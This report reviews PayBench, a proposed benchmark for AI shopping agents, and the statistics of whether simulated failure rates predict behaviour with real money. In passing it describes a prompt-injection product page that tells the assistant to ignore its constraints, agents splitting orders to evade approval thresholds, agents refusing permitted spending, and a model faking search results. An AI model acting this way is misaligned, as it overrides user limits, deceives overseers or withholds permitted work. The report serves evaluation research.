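# Do failure rates from simulated shops and payments predict how AI agents behave with real money?

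## The question and the plan to test it

AI shopping agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser and a payment card. A user types an instruction, and the agent searches for products, compares them and pays. Developers mostly test these agents in simulated shops, with invented merchants and fake balances, because mistakes there cost no real money.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a replacement charger for under $50. The agent picks one listed below that price but pays $53.98 at checkout because the shop adds shipping. If the agent makes this mistake in 10% of simulated purchases, should the user expect it in 10% of real ones? The real rate could be higher, since a real checkout page may be messier than a simulated one and may show the shipping charge late. It could also be lower if the agent is more careful with money it believes is real.

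The charger example comes from PayBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that Conor Plunkett has proposed on Manifund, a website where donors fund public-benefit projects. Plunkett works on payment infrastructure for AI agents at Crossmint, which bought Plunkett's AI start-up in 2024. The plan is a useful starting point because it directly checks whether simulated failure rates stay similar in a more realistic setting, then has a stage with real money.

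### Runs, failures and settings

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. A scenario is one test case, made up of an instruction, the rules in force, what the agent sees, and an answer key. A run is one attempt by an agent at a scenario. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the agent does something wrong according to the answer key.

Model output is partly random, so the same agent can pass a scenario and then fail it. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore run each test case several times. In a shopping benchmark released in November 2026, Visa gave 22 models three attempts each at 15 scenarios. The models passed 57.2% of all runs, but they passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. A test with one run per scenario would have counted many models as passing scenarios that they fail on another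 try.

Tests can take place in three kinds of setting:

- A mock environment is fully invented, with made-up merchants, checkout pages and balances.
- A sandbox is more realistic but still closed, and no real money moves in it.
- A live environment has real merchants or customers, and payments that settle.

Transfer is the degree to which a result from one of these settings holds in a more realistic one.

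A test can be real in at least two ways, in who is on the other side of the deal and in whether money moves, and it can change one without the other. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks in which the agents bought financial data from simulated sellers but made real payments in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The sums were tiny (one task that all 12 models passed cost $0.03 in purchases). Of 960 payment runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those failures, about 12% of all runs, involved a payment or budget error. That 12% is therefore an error rate for real payments to simulated sellers.

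### The simulated phase of PayBench

Plunkett's main hypothesis is that agents will often complete a task superficially while breaking an underlying commercial constraint. For example, an agent might buy a working charger but go over budget. A payment system would detect no problem with that transaction, but PayBench evaluates whether the agent should have attempted it at all.

Each scenario specifies a situation, a right answer, the stakes and a payment capability. The situation covers the user's request, the rule in force, and everything the agent can see: budget, permitted merchants, prices, shipping, tax and the checkout page. The right answer is to buy, to ask for approval or to refuse, and where it is to buy, the scenario lists the acceptable options. The stakes are high if a mistake would be irreversible or expensive, or would involve a sensitive matter of privacy or approval. They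 are low if a mistake would waste a small, recoverable sum. In the simulated phase, the agent pays with a pretend card that has a fake balance. Plunkett has left other payment methods, such as digital currency wallets, for future work.

The scenarios fall into five categories:

- **Spend limits.** The agent must keep to a cap that counts tax, shipping, fees, currency conversion and recurring charges. The charger belongs here.
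- **Authorization scope.** The agent may buy only from allowed merchants and in allowed categories. In one example a user wants office coffee from the usual supplier, and the cheapest result is from a merchant nobody has approved.
- **Consent and escalation.** The agent must fetch a human when a rule requires it. One trap is a $130 order that an agent could split into two $65 orders to slip under a $100 approval threshold.
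- **Privacy and disclosure.** The agent should reveal only the data it needs to finish the task.
- **Adversarial robustness.** The agent must resist deceptive pages and prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page to hijack the model reading it. In Plunkett's example a product page instructs the assistant to ignore its constraints and add a premium warranty.

Computers can score spending errors fairly easily, and other benchmarks already do. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents must assemble a basket of compatible items with a valid combination of coupons. The scoring software rebuilds the basket from the agent's answer and compares the final payable total with the budget, so an agent gets no credit for a low list price.

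PayBench is distinctive because it uses matched pairs. For every trap, where the agent should stop or ask, Plunkett plans a lookalike with one detail changed so that going ahead is fine. For the charger, the lookalike could be the same product and instruction with cheaper shipping, which keeps the total under $50. An agent that has learned to be cautious around checkout pages will treat both cases the same way and get one of them wrong.

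The simulated phase has 50 scenarios, ten per category, arranged in 25 pairs. Plunkett would run three models on them, one from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one with open weights that anyone can download. Each model would run under three control conditions: no policy, a policy written into its instructions, and hard limits in the payment tool that hold whatever the agent decides. With five runs per scenario, the total is 50 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 2,250 runs. Each model would get only 125 runs on traps under each condition, and only 25 of those would fall in any one category, spread across just five different traps.

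The choice of three models may matter more than the number of runs. When a seller in Chen and colleagues' benchmark asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine times, while its Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. OpenAI's models differed about as much. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Saying that "agents overpay in 20% of cases" would therefore mean very little without naming the model. Whether failure rates transfer also has to be tested for each model, and a result for three models may not hold for others.

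Some scenarios depend on preferences that the user never stated. To decide what counts as wrong in these, Plunkett would show ten people the instruction and the options and ask what they would have wanted the agent to do. Plunkett would keep a scenario only if at least seven of the ten agreed, and would otherwise reword or drop it. The respondents would also mark each option as acceptable or unacceptable, so that judging whether a purchase was reasonable becomes a yes-or-no check.

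A panel of ten is small enough that, if the public were split evenly between two answers, seven or more respondents would still pick the benchmark's preferred answer about 17% of the time by chance. The later phase would use around 50 respondents, which lowers that chance to well below 1% at the same 70% bar. The filter also removes ambiguous instructions, which real users do give, and adding respondents won't fix that. Even the charger request is arguable, since a person who asks for something "under $50" may mean the listed price. The benchmark's failure rates could transfer perfectly to real shops for clear requests, and we would still learn little from them about ambiguous ones.

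### Why PayBench reports two rates together

Plunkett plans to always publish its two main measures together. The unsafe action rate is the share of cases in which the agent goes ahead when it should have stopped, asked or refused. The false refusal rate is the share of cases in which the agent stops or asks although it was allowed to go ahead. Both are needed because an agent that refuses every purchase is useless, yet it scores 0% on unsafe actions, and only its 100% false refusal rate reveals the problem. As an opposite reference point, Plunkett includes a crude rule that always buys the cheapest option and never asks.

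Suppose a written policy cuts an agent's unsafe action rate from 30% to 10% while its false refusals rise from 5% to 40%. The policy has mostly made the agent overcautious, but it would look like a success if only the unsafe action rate were measured. Plunkett calls the set of best available trade-offs the safety-autonomy frontier, and what matters is which safeguards improve one rate without making the other much worse. An earlier version of the proposal on Manifund had a single primary metric, the unsafe payment rate, with false refusals among the secondary ones. The change to judging safeguards on both rates seems clearly right. *ManagerBench*, a test of language models in managerial decisions, similarly treats safety and usefulness as a trade-off. Every scenario in it forces a choice between a harmful action that achieves the goal and a safe one that does worse on it.

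Both kinds of error occur in practice. In Visa's benchmark, 54% of failed runs (roughly 23% of all runs) still ended in a purchase, and the other failures ended without one. Monperrus, Toady and colleagues gave eleven agents a $5 credit card and told them to spend it however they wished. Seven refused, and three gave the money to charity. The study is tiny and rather tongue-in-cheek, and such a strange instruction may invite suspicion. Still, the agents that refused had explicit permission to spend the money.

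Measuring unsafe actions and false refusals separately also matters for testing transfer, because the two rates could move in opposite directions between settings. An agent that is more cautious when it thinks the money is real would commit fewer unsafe actions but more false refusals. Its overall failure rate might stay the same, so comparing only that rate would suggest good transfer even though the agent's behaviour had changed a lot.

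Read literally, Plunkett's definitions leave some failures out of both headline rates. Some of the example scenarios have a right purchase and a wrong one. In one, the hotel policy allows only refundable bookings, and the agent takes a cheaper room that it can't cancel. Any user would call this a failure, but neither rate counts it, because the agent didn't need to stop and didn't refuse. The definitions also don't settle whether the unsafe action rate is a share of all scenarios or only of the traps, so an agent that falls for every trap could score either 50% or 100%. Plunkett can fix both problems easily, but anyone comparing PayBench rates with rates from real purchases would need them fixed first.

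### The sandbox phase and the step to real money

The next phase would expand the set to 250 scenarios, 50 per category, with more varied merchants, stronger adversarial pressure and vaguer instructions. Plunkett would also double the control conditions from three to six by adding a structured policy (the rules in machine-readable form), a preflight check (a tool the agent must call before paying, which returns "allow", "block" or "approval required") and a human approval gate. Five to ten people would attempt a sample of the same tasks to show how hard they are, and a separate test would vary whether the agent is told it is being evaluated.

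Plunkett wants to vary one safeguard at a time and also to report interactions, such as whether hard limits and human approval together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. As written, these aims conflict, because measuring an interaction requires runs with both safeguards on, and none of the six listed conditions combines safeguards.

The budget also looks tight. If the sandbox phase keeps three models and five runs per scenario, it needs 22,500 runs. The proposal allows $3,000 for models, data connections and computing, or about 13 cents per run. Chen and colleagues spent an average of 1.5 cents per research question on GPT-6 Luna and $2.20 on Claude Fable 5.2. Those questions probably take more work than buying a charger, but a strong model could still use up the budget before the runs are finished.

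In this phase's most direct test of transfer, Plunkett would rerun 25 scenarios from the simulated phase in the sandbox to see whether the simulated failure rates predict the sandbox ones. Plunkett rightly adds that a weak correlation would itself be worth publishing, but with only 25 scenarios, one could also come from noise.

Both sides of this comparison are simulations. In the sandbox, no merchant ships anything and no payment settles. If the failure rates agree, that is evidence that they carry over from one artificial setting to another, which may be more detailed. The comparison can't reveal the effects of anything the two settings share, such as the absence of real merchants or an agent's suspicion that it is in a test. It also doesn't test whether the rates carry over from the sandbox to a live environment, which is what the card's owner cares about.

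Even the narrower comparison is hard to interpret because Plunkett has not specified how the sandbox differs from the mock environment. The sandbox might have realistic web pages instead of simple text, a payment processor's test system instead of a fake balance, or just more merchants. Agreement between the two settings would be more impressive the more they differ, and close to meaningless if they barely differ.

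Plunkett also doesn't explain how to choose the 25 scenarios. There are 25 traps, so the plan may be to rerun only those, which would test whether unsafe action rates carry over but not false refusal rates. The 25 can't all come in whole pairs, because 25 is odd. A random draw would at least represent the original 50 fairly, whereas picking the scenarios that are easiest to rebuild in the sandbox would favour those that already resemble it. The plan doesn't specify which models and safeguards the rerun includes, or how low a correlation must be to count as weak.

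The last phase would use real money, but Plunkett describes it only briefly. It would involve very small amounts, prepaid cards, strict caps and prior review. The requested funding does not cover this phase. Plunkett does not say how many purchases would be made or commit to repeating the earlier scenarios. Without that repetition, there would be no matched simulated failure rate to compare with the rate from live purchases.

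In the earlier version of the proposal, Plunkett wrote that it would most likely fail because the benchmark was "too synthetic" to capture enough commercial complexity. Plunkett's remedy was to base scenarios on practical failures such as subscription traps and shipping overages. That makes the situations plausible, but it doesn't show whether agents behave the same way in them outside a simulation. Only the later version includes a check aimed at that question.

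### Funding and results

The donation record of Kidd, who heads the AI safety research programme MATS and distributes grants through Manifund, lists a completed gift of $2,000 to PayBench. Manifund pays a project once donors' offers reach the minimum its creator set, which is $3,000 for PayBench. The project has therefore probably raised at least that much, including $1,000 or more from other donors.

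The minimum funding covers the 50 simulated scenarios, the mock environment, the ten-person survey, initial runs and a first report, but not the transfer check. Plunkett lists the transfer check, the 250 scenarios and the six control conditions among the things that full funding of $35,000 would allow. The proposal links to no code or results, and PayBench has not yet produced a simulated failure rate to compare with real purchases.

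## How to measure whether simulated rates predict real ones

PayBench's transfer check would produce a correlation between failure rates in the mock environment and in the sandbox. That correlation would help a user choose between two shopping agents, since the user needs to know which one fails less often. But a user deciding whether to give an agent a card at all needs to know how often it fails, and even a high correlation may not establish that.

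### Five claims that "predict" can cover

The word "predict" can refer to at least five claims, and each needs its own statistic.

| Claim | What to compare | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking of models | Each model's failure rate in both settings | Rank correlation across models |
| Same ranking of scenarios | One model's failure rate on each scenario in both settings | Correlation across scenarios |
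| Same kinds of failure | The share of failures that involve overspending, a wrong merchant and so on | Half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares |
| Same absolute rate | The two failure rates themselves | Their difference or ratio |
| Same effect of a safeguard | The drop in failure rate when the safeguard is on | The difference between the two drops, or the share of failures removed in each setting |

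A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when real rates are plotted against simulated ones. The Spearman correlation uses the models' ranks instead of their rates, so the size of the gaps between rates doesn't affect it. For n models with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's simulated rank and its real rank.

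Any of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of purchases both in simulation and in real shops. In simulation, 60% of its failures are overspending, 30% are purchases from the wrong merchant and 10% are privacy leaks. In real shops, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The simulation predicted the absolute rate correctly but got the mix of failures wrong. A user who set a strict spending limit because of the simulated results would still be exposed to privacy leaks, the most common failure in real shops.

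Whether a safeguard has the same effect in simulation and in real shops depends on whether the effect is measured as a relative reduction in failures or in percentage points. If a written policy cuts failures from 30% to 10% in simulation and from 3% to 1% in real shops, it removes two thirds of failures in both, but the reduction is 20 percentage points in simulation and 2 in real shops. The relative reduction is probably enough for a developer choosing between safeguards. Someone weighing prevented mistakes against extra false refusals needs the percentage points.

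PayBench's three models are too few to test whether the simulated ranking of models predicts the real one. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match the real one a sixth of the time. The transfer check works better for the ranking of scenarios, because there are 25 of them. But Plunkett mainly wants to compare safeguards, and a correlation across scenarios doesn't measure whether a safeguard helps as much in the real setting as in the simulated one.

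### Correlation is not calibration

Suppose three agents fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of simulated purchases and in 1%, 2% and 3% of real ones. Both correlations are 1, but calibration (the agreement between predicted and observed rates) is very poor because every simulated rate is ten times too high. Someone using the simulation to pick the best agent would pick correctly, while someone who rejected all three because a 10% failure rate is too risky would turn down an agent that fails in only 1% of real purchases. If the simulated and real rates were swapped, both correlations would still be 1, but the simulation would make the agents look ten times safer than they are.

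A simulator can also match the average real rate while getting individual rates wrong. If the real rates were 30%, 20% and 10%, their average would equal the simulated average, but the ranking would be reversed. *Mean bias error*, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) reports for a simulator of surgical robots, is the average of simulated minus real success rates. It shows whether a simulator is too harsh or too lenient overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A report on calibration should therefore also include the size of the individual errors.

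For rare failures, a ratio is usually more informative than a difference, because 3% is only two points above 1% but three times as high. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used a ratio to check forecasts of how ChatGPT models would misbehave after release. The researchers took conversations that users had had with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and later compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate in actual use. They divided the larger rate by the smaller, so predicting twice the true rate counts as the same error as predicting half of it.

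Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release, predicted and actual rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the forecast was far too low for "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The correlation can be high despite an error this large when the other behaviours range from very rare to fairly common.

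Williams and colleagues also compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with a naive forecast that each type of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation beat the naive forecast on only 11 of 20 types, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 types whose rates had changed by at least half, it won on 8. I expect any test of shopping agents to need a similar baseline, such as the previous model's failure rate in real shops.

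Their evaluation also covers whether real use produces an important kind of failure that nobody had listed, which the five claims leave out. Rerunning PayBench's own scenarios can't reveal a kind of failure outside its five categories.

### What robotics researchers found

Robotics researchers measured early on how well simulation predicts real performance, because trials with physical robots are slow and can damage things. For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a lab room in 3D and had nine navigation models steer a robot through both the room and its virtual copy, with 405 runs in each. They called the Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. For success rates, it was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in the simulation, while real success rates varied widely.

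Part of the cause was that the virtual robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Models learned to exploit the sliding to take shortcuts. With sliding turned off and the other simulator settings tuned, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

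The explanation is convincing, but the improved figures probably overstate the gain. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and chose the best one using the same nine models they report results for. Nine models are also very few, so a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.55 to 0.75.

A mock shop could have a similar quirk. If its checkout always shows shipping before payment, an agent that never checks for late charges will do well there but overspend on a site that adds them at the last step. The risk is greater for agents trained in mock shops, because the navigation models learned to slide during training.

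How well simulated results predict real ones also depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches the real task. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the same coefficient was −0.475 for a general robotics benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real tasks. A good score on a generic shopping benchmark may likewise be a poor predictor of how an agent behaves in a particular shop.

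Spearman correlations ignore the size of the gap between models' real success rates, so they can treat a trivial ranking mistake like a serious one. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* to fix this. Whenever the simulation puts two models in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between their real success rates. The measure is the average of each model's largest penalty. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

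Suppose agents A, B and C fail in 2%, 3% and 20% of real purchases. A simulation that swaps A and B in the ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with the real rates, and so does one that swaps B and C. Swapping A and B would hardly matter to a user, but swapping B and C could lead someone to choose an agent that fails 20% of the time over one that fails 3%. The mean maximum rank violation is about 0.007 for the first swap and 0.113 for the second.

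Li and colleagues built a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER to preserve the relative performance of models, and explicitly did not aim for a one-to-one copy of real behaviour. They tested six models on one robot's tasks. The average rank violation was 0.056, and the average Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.924.

Several later simulators also do better on rankings than on absolute rates. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team checked a video-generating model used as a simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of a robot model accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes cases where the simulation matches the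 real trend but not the real level, and attributes part of the gap to having only 16 to 27 episodes per model version. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) has one of the best results, with a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 against 752 real picking tasks. For opening and closing tasks, which had fewer real episodes, the correlations were positive but less certain.

A simulator that ranked older models well may not do so for newer ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five recent robot models. SIMPLER's average Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.402 and 0.400, while the best simulator, REALM, reached 0.785 and 0.700. The comparison with the 2024 test is imperfect because the robot and tasks were different, and each combination of model, task and type of change got only five real runs.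 Still, I would not assume that a shop simulator validated on last year's agents works for this year's.

The same comparison shows why rankings and kinds of failure need separate tests. When the researchers varied the wording of instructions, the VLA-Arena simulator ranked the five models in the same order as tests on real robots. But changing the layout of objects hurt performance most in the simulator, while unfamiliar objects hurt it most on real robots. A developer relying on the simulator could have picked the best model but then worked on a less damaging weakness.

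Pooling results across tasks can also inflate a correlation. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its Pearson and Spearman correlations over 16 pairs of a training method and a task. If some tasks are hard both in simulation and in reality, the correlation can be high even when the simulation doesn't show which methods work better. *H2RBench* avoids this in its rank violation measure, which it computes within each task before averaging. A shopping benchmark that pooled models and scenarios would need the same precaution.

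### How much noise a check of 25 scenarios would have

Suppose PayBench's transfer check gives a correlation of 0.5 across its 25 scenarios. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.75, which ranges from almost no relationship to a strong one.

The small number of runs also pulls the correlation towards zero. With five runs per scenario, the measured failure rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. A scenario with a true failure probability of 30% will often come out at 0% or 60% by chance. These chance errors in the mock environment are unrelated to those in the sandbox, so the measured rates correlate less strongly than the true rates do.

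*Reliability* is the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from true differences between scenarios. To see how low it could be, suppose the true failure probabilities average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2:

- The variance between scenarios is 0.2² = 0.04.
- A single run of a scenario with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p). Averaged over the scenarios, this is 0.3 − (0.3² + 0.04) = 0.17.
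- Averaging five runs cuts that noise to 0.17 / 5 = 0.034.
- The reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.034), or about 0.54.

The attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman, puts the expected observed correlation at roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both settings have a reliability of 0.54, a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.54, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.27.

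With both problems present, and under these assumptions, 95% of such checks would give a correlation between about 0.18 and 0.77 if the true correlation were perfect, and between −0.40 and 0.40 if there were no true relationship. An observed correlation of 0.3 would fit either case. So if Plunkett published a weak correlation as evidence against transfer, noise alone could have produced that result.

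Running each scenario 20 times in both settings would raise the reliability to about 0.82. Perfect transfer would then usually give a correlation between 0.64 and 0.92, well above what chance produces. This would take 500 runs per model in each setting instead of 125. If only the simulated scenarios were run 20 times, perfect transfer would give a correlation of about 0.67, which matters for any later test where real purchases are the expensive part. Adding scenarios while keeping five runs of each would narrow the interval, but its center would stay near 0.54.

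These figures depend on the assumed spread of failure probabilities, and real agents may be more consistent than the example assumes. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level, compared with 0.19 in the example above. At the GAIA values, five runs would raise reliability to about 0.69 to 0.94, making perfect transfer much easier to recognise.

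Reliability is lower when failures are rare. If failure probabilities average 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs give a reliability of only 0.22. An agent that people would trust with a card is probably closer to this case, at least on ordinary purchases.

Plunkett could estimate the reliability from PayBench's own repeated runs and publish it beside the correlation. In theory, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities would recover the true correlation. But this correction is unstable in small samples, so adding runs is a safer remedy. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a psychology paper, reports a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80 in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

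### Why repeated runs are not independent cases

Rerunning 25 scenarios five times gives 125 runs per model, but these are not 125 independent purchases, because rerunning the charger scenario adds no information about the office coffee scenario. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question in this way, because the usual standard error formula assumes independent draws.

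With the same assumed probabilities as before, the pooled formula gives a failure rate of 30% plus or minus 8 points. If the 25 scenarios are meant to represent shopping tasks in general, the correct margin is about 11 points, because the 125 runs give only as much precision as about 71 independent runs. Running every scenario 1,000 times would shrink the pooled margin to 0.6 points, but the correct margin would still be nearly 8 points because the number of scenarios would still be 25.

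Repeated runs add less information when an agent behaves consistently. At the top of the GAIA range, 125 runs would give only about as much information as 30 independent ones. So for estimating an average failure rate, new scenarios are usually a better use of money than more runs, as Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude. For a correlation across scenarios, extra runs also reduce attenuation. PayBench needs both an average failure rate and a correlation, which is a reason to choose the number of runs after a small pilot instead of fixing it at five.

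Plunkett's plan on Manifund includes confidence intervals for all rates. One simple way to calculate them is to resample whole scenarios, with all their runs, and see how much the result changes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this for any group of related items. In PayBench the group should probably be the matched pair, since a trap and its lookalike share nearly all their text. On one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

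The two settings also need the same rule for runs that break for technical reasons. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reruns each task five times and drops runs that failed because of problems such as exhausted credit or a dead sandbox, so that the score reflects only the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, because users would experience them as failures. Either rule is defensible, but using one in simulation and the other in real shops would create a gap in failure rates unrelated to the agent.

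Even with perfect transfer, individual runs will often have different outcomes. In the example with an average failure probability of 0.3, two runs of the same scenario in the same setting would differ 34% of the time. A mismatch between one simulated run and one real run is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the settings. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found different outcomes in 26.8% of matched runs on real shops and their copies, and some of those mismatches could be due to chance.

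Testing a safeguard on shared scenarios can make the estimate of its effect more precise. PayBench runs each scenario with and without a safeguard, so Plunkett can subtract one failure rate from the other for each scenario. Hard scenarios tend to be hard in both conditions, and the subtraction removes much of that shared difficulty. If the two sets of rates vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, using the same scenarios in both conditions halves the variance of the estimated effect compared with using different ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea to several models answering the same questions, using a statistical model that estimates differences between the models while allowing for groups of related questions.

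Testing whether a safeguard works as well in real shops as in simulated ones takes a lot of data, because it requires estimating four failure rates, with and without the safeguard in each setting. If each rate had an independent standard error of 5 percentage points, the difference between the two effects would have a standard error of 10 points and a 95% margin of error of about 20. That is as large as the effect of a safeguard that cuts failures from 30% to 10%. Using the same scenarios in all four conditions would reduce the margin, but a test with 25 scenarios and five runs of each could easily fail to detect that a safeguard is only half as effective in real shops.

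## Copied shops compared with live shops

The most direct way to check a simulated shop is to copy a real one, give an agent the same tasks in both, and compare the results. Savadikar and colleagues did this with three online shops, and OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded almost equally often on the live shops and the copies. A comparison covering other kinds of website found much larger gaps, but neither comparison included a real purchase.

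### How a live shop becomes a copy

A usable copy of a shop needs working pages, a product catalogue, search and a cart, all of which developers can build by hand. Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) built replicas of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Uber, for *REAL*. They fixed all prices, stock levels and dates to make results repeatable. They also logged agents in automatically and removed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Researchers can switch on slow loading or error messages in these replicas, but products never sell out overnight and the search box never moves.

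Savadikar and colleagues, nearly all of them affiliated with the e-commerce company Shopify, automated the copying:

1. A program downloads the live shop's main pages, public catalogue and policies.
2. A planning agent lists the features to explore, such as navigation, filters and the cart. Other agents browse the shop, try out one feature each and describe it in writing, leaving out brand and product names.
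3. A language model merges the descriptions into a written specification, which also includes a list of features and statistics such as the price range.
4. Coding agents build the copy from the specification, one feature at a time. Automatic checks and other agents look for broken links, cart errors and visual flaws, which the coding agents then fix.

The specification can contain only what the exploring agents noticed. For one cookware shop, it lists 164 products, a "Load more" button after the first 24 products in a collection, and a cart that gives no shipping estimate. The live shop also had a newsletter pop-up, but it never appeared while the agents were exploring, so they could note only that it existed. A shipping charge left out of the cart could push the $50 charger over budget, but that charge would appear at checkout, and the copies have only a mock checkout.

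The copies also leave out logins, personalised pages, changing stock, design experiments, outside services and variable loading times. An agent has fewer ways to get lost in them. Savadikar and colleagues counted the actions that lead from one page state to another, such as opening the homepage menu. Seven live shops averaged 314 of these actions and three simulated shops averaged 188, largely because the simulated shops omit external links and marketing pages.

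Those three simulated shops had invented products and brands. To compare agent behaviour, Savadikar and colleagues instead built "twins", which keep the real product data and change only details such as names, locations and contact information. An extra agent checked that each twin looked like the original. The results below therefore apply to unusually close copies. Mock shops with invented catalogues, like those in PayBench's first phase, could match live shops less well.

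Making a copy is cheap. An invented shop built with GPT-5.5 cost about $60, and human checking time eventually fell to around ten minutes. PayBench could probably afford several for its sandbox phase.

### GPT-5 in three shops and their twins

The tasks ranged from finding a named product to longer sequences that combined several skills. In one longer task, the agent had to open the knife collection, filter by colour or sort by price, choose a chef's knife and add it to the cart. GPT-5 attempted each task three times on the live shop and three times on its copy.

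| Task | Success on live shops | Success on twins | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a named product | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Finding a substitute | 88.9% | 93.3% | +4.4 |
| Browsing a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% | −2.2 |
| Filtering products | 66.7% | 75.8% | +9.1 |
| Longer shopping journeys | 60.4% | 55.6% | −4.8 |
| Looking up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% | +22.3 |
| Looking up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% | +11.1 |
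| All tasks | 72.7% | 72.4% | −0.3 |

The agent also took almost the same number of steps, averaging 13.1 in the live shops and 13.3 in the twins. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash also succeeded about as often in the twins as in the live shops, though Savadikar and colleagues published the detailed breakdown only for GPT-5.

The overall success rates are very close, but the true difference could be larger. The published percentages suggest about 330 runs each on the copied and live shops, which would put the margin of error on the difference at about 6 percentage points, and probably more because the runs share tasks and shops. Three shops are also too few to show how much the gap varies from one shop to another.

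The overall match also depends on the mix of tasks. The twins were easier for filtering and policy lookup but harder for the longer journeys, and these differences cancelled out. If all seven task families counted equally, the average success rate would be 64.5% on the live shops and 70.2% on the twins. For a user who mostly asks an agent to check returns policies, the twin's forecast would be much less accurate than the overall rates suggest.

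The 22-point gap for returns policies might still be noise. The success rates of 44.4% and 66.7% match four and six successes out of nine runs, which would fit one task attempted three times in each of three shops. Savadikar and colleagues attribute the easier policy lookups and filtering to the twins' cleaner page code and shorter policy pages. That is plausible, but a difference of two runs would be too small to confirm it.

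### Testing the correlations

Across the seven task families, the correlation between live and twin success rates was 0.954. With only seven points, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.71 to 0.99. Much of the correlation comes from shipping-policy lookup, which was by far the hardest task in both settings. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.87, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.99. Twin success rates clearly separate very easy tasks from very hard ones, but it's less clear how well they rank the tasks in between.

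The correlation of 0.960 across six patterns of failure is even more fragile. The most common pattern, missing a page the agent was required to visit, accounted for 40.0% of failures in the live shops and 41.7% in the twins. Without that pattern, the correlation falls to about 0.64. The measure suggested earlier for comparing kinds of failure, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is clearer. It is about 12 percentage points, which means that roughly one failure in eight would have to change category for the two mixes to match. That is good agreement.

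Savadikar and colleagues conclude that the twins test the same skills at similar difficulty but are not exact replicas, because 26.8% of matched runs had different outcomes. Chance alone could produce more disagreement than that. If every task had a 72.5% chance of success, two independent runs in the same shop would disagree about 40% of the time (2 × 0.725 × 0.275).

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the disagreement expected from chance. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on some tasks and always fail on the rest, so two runs in the same shop would never disagree, and copying would account for the whole 26.8%. Comparing live runs of the same task with each other would show how much disagreement the twins add. If live runs disagree about 25% of the time, the twins add almost no disagreement, but if they disagree only 5% of the time, the twins often change the outcome.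 Savadikar and colleagues may already have the data to calculate this, since they have three live runs per task.

### Who judged the runs, and what counted as failure

GPT-5 also judged whether each run had succeeded. *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 copied websites, shows how much the choice of judge can change the measured failure rate. With one agent setup, GPT-6 Astra failed 13.3% of the test tasks according to scripted checks but 4.6% according to a model-based judge.

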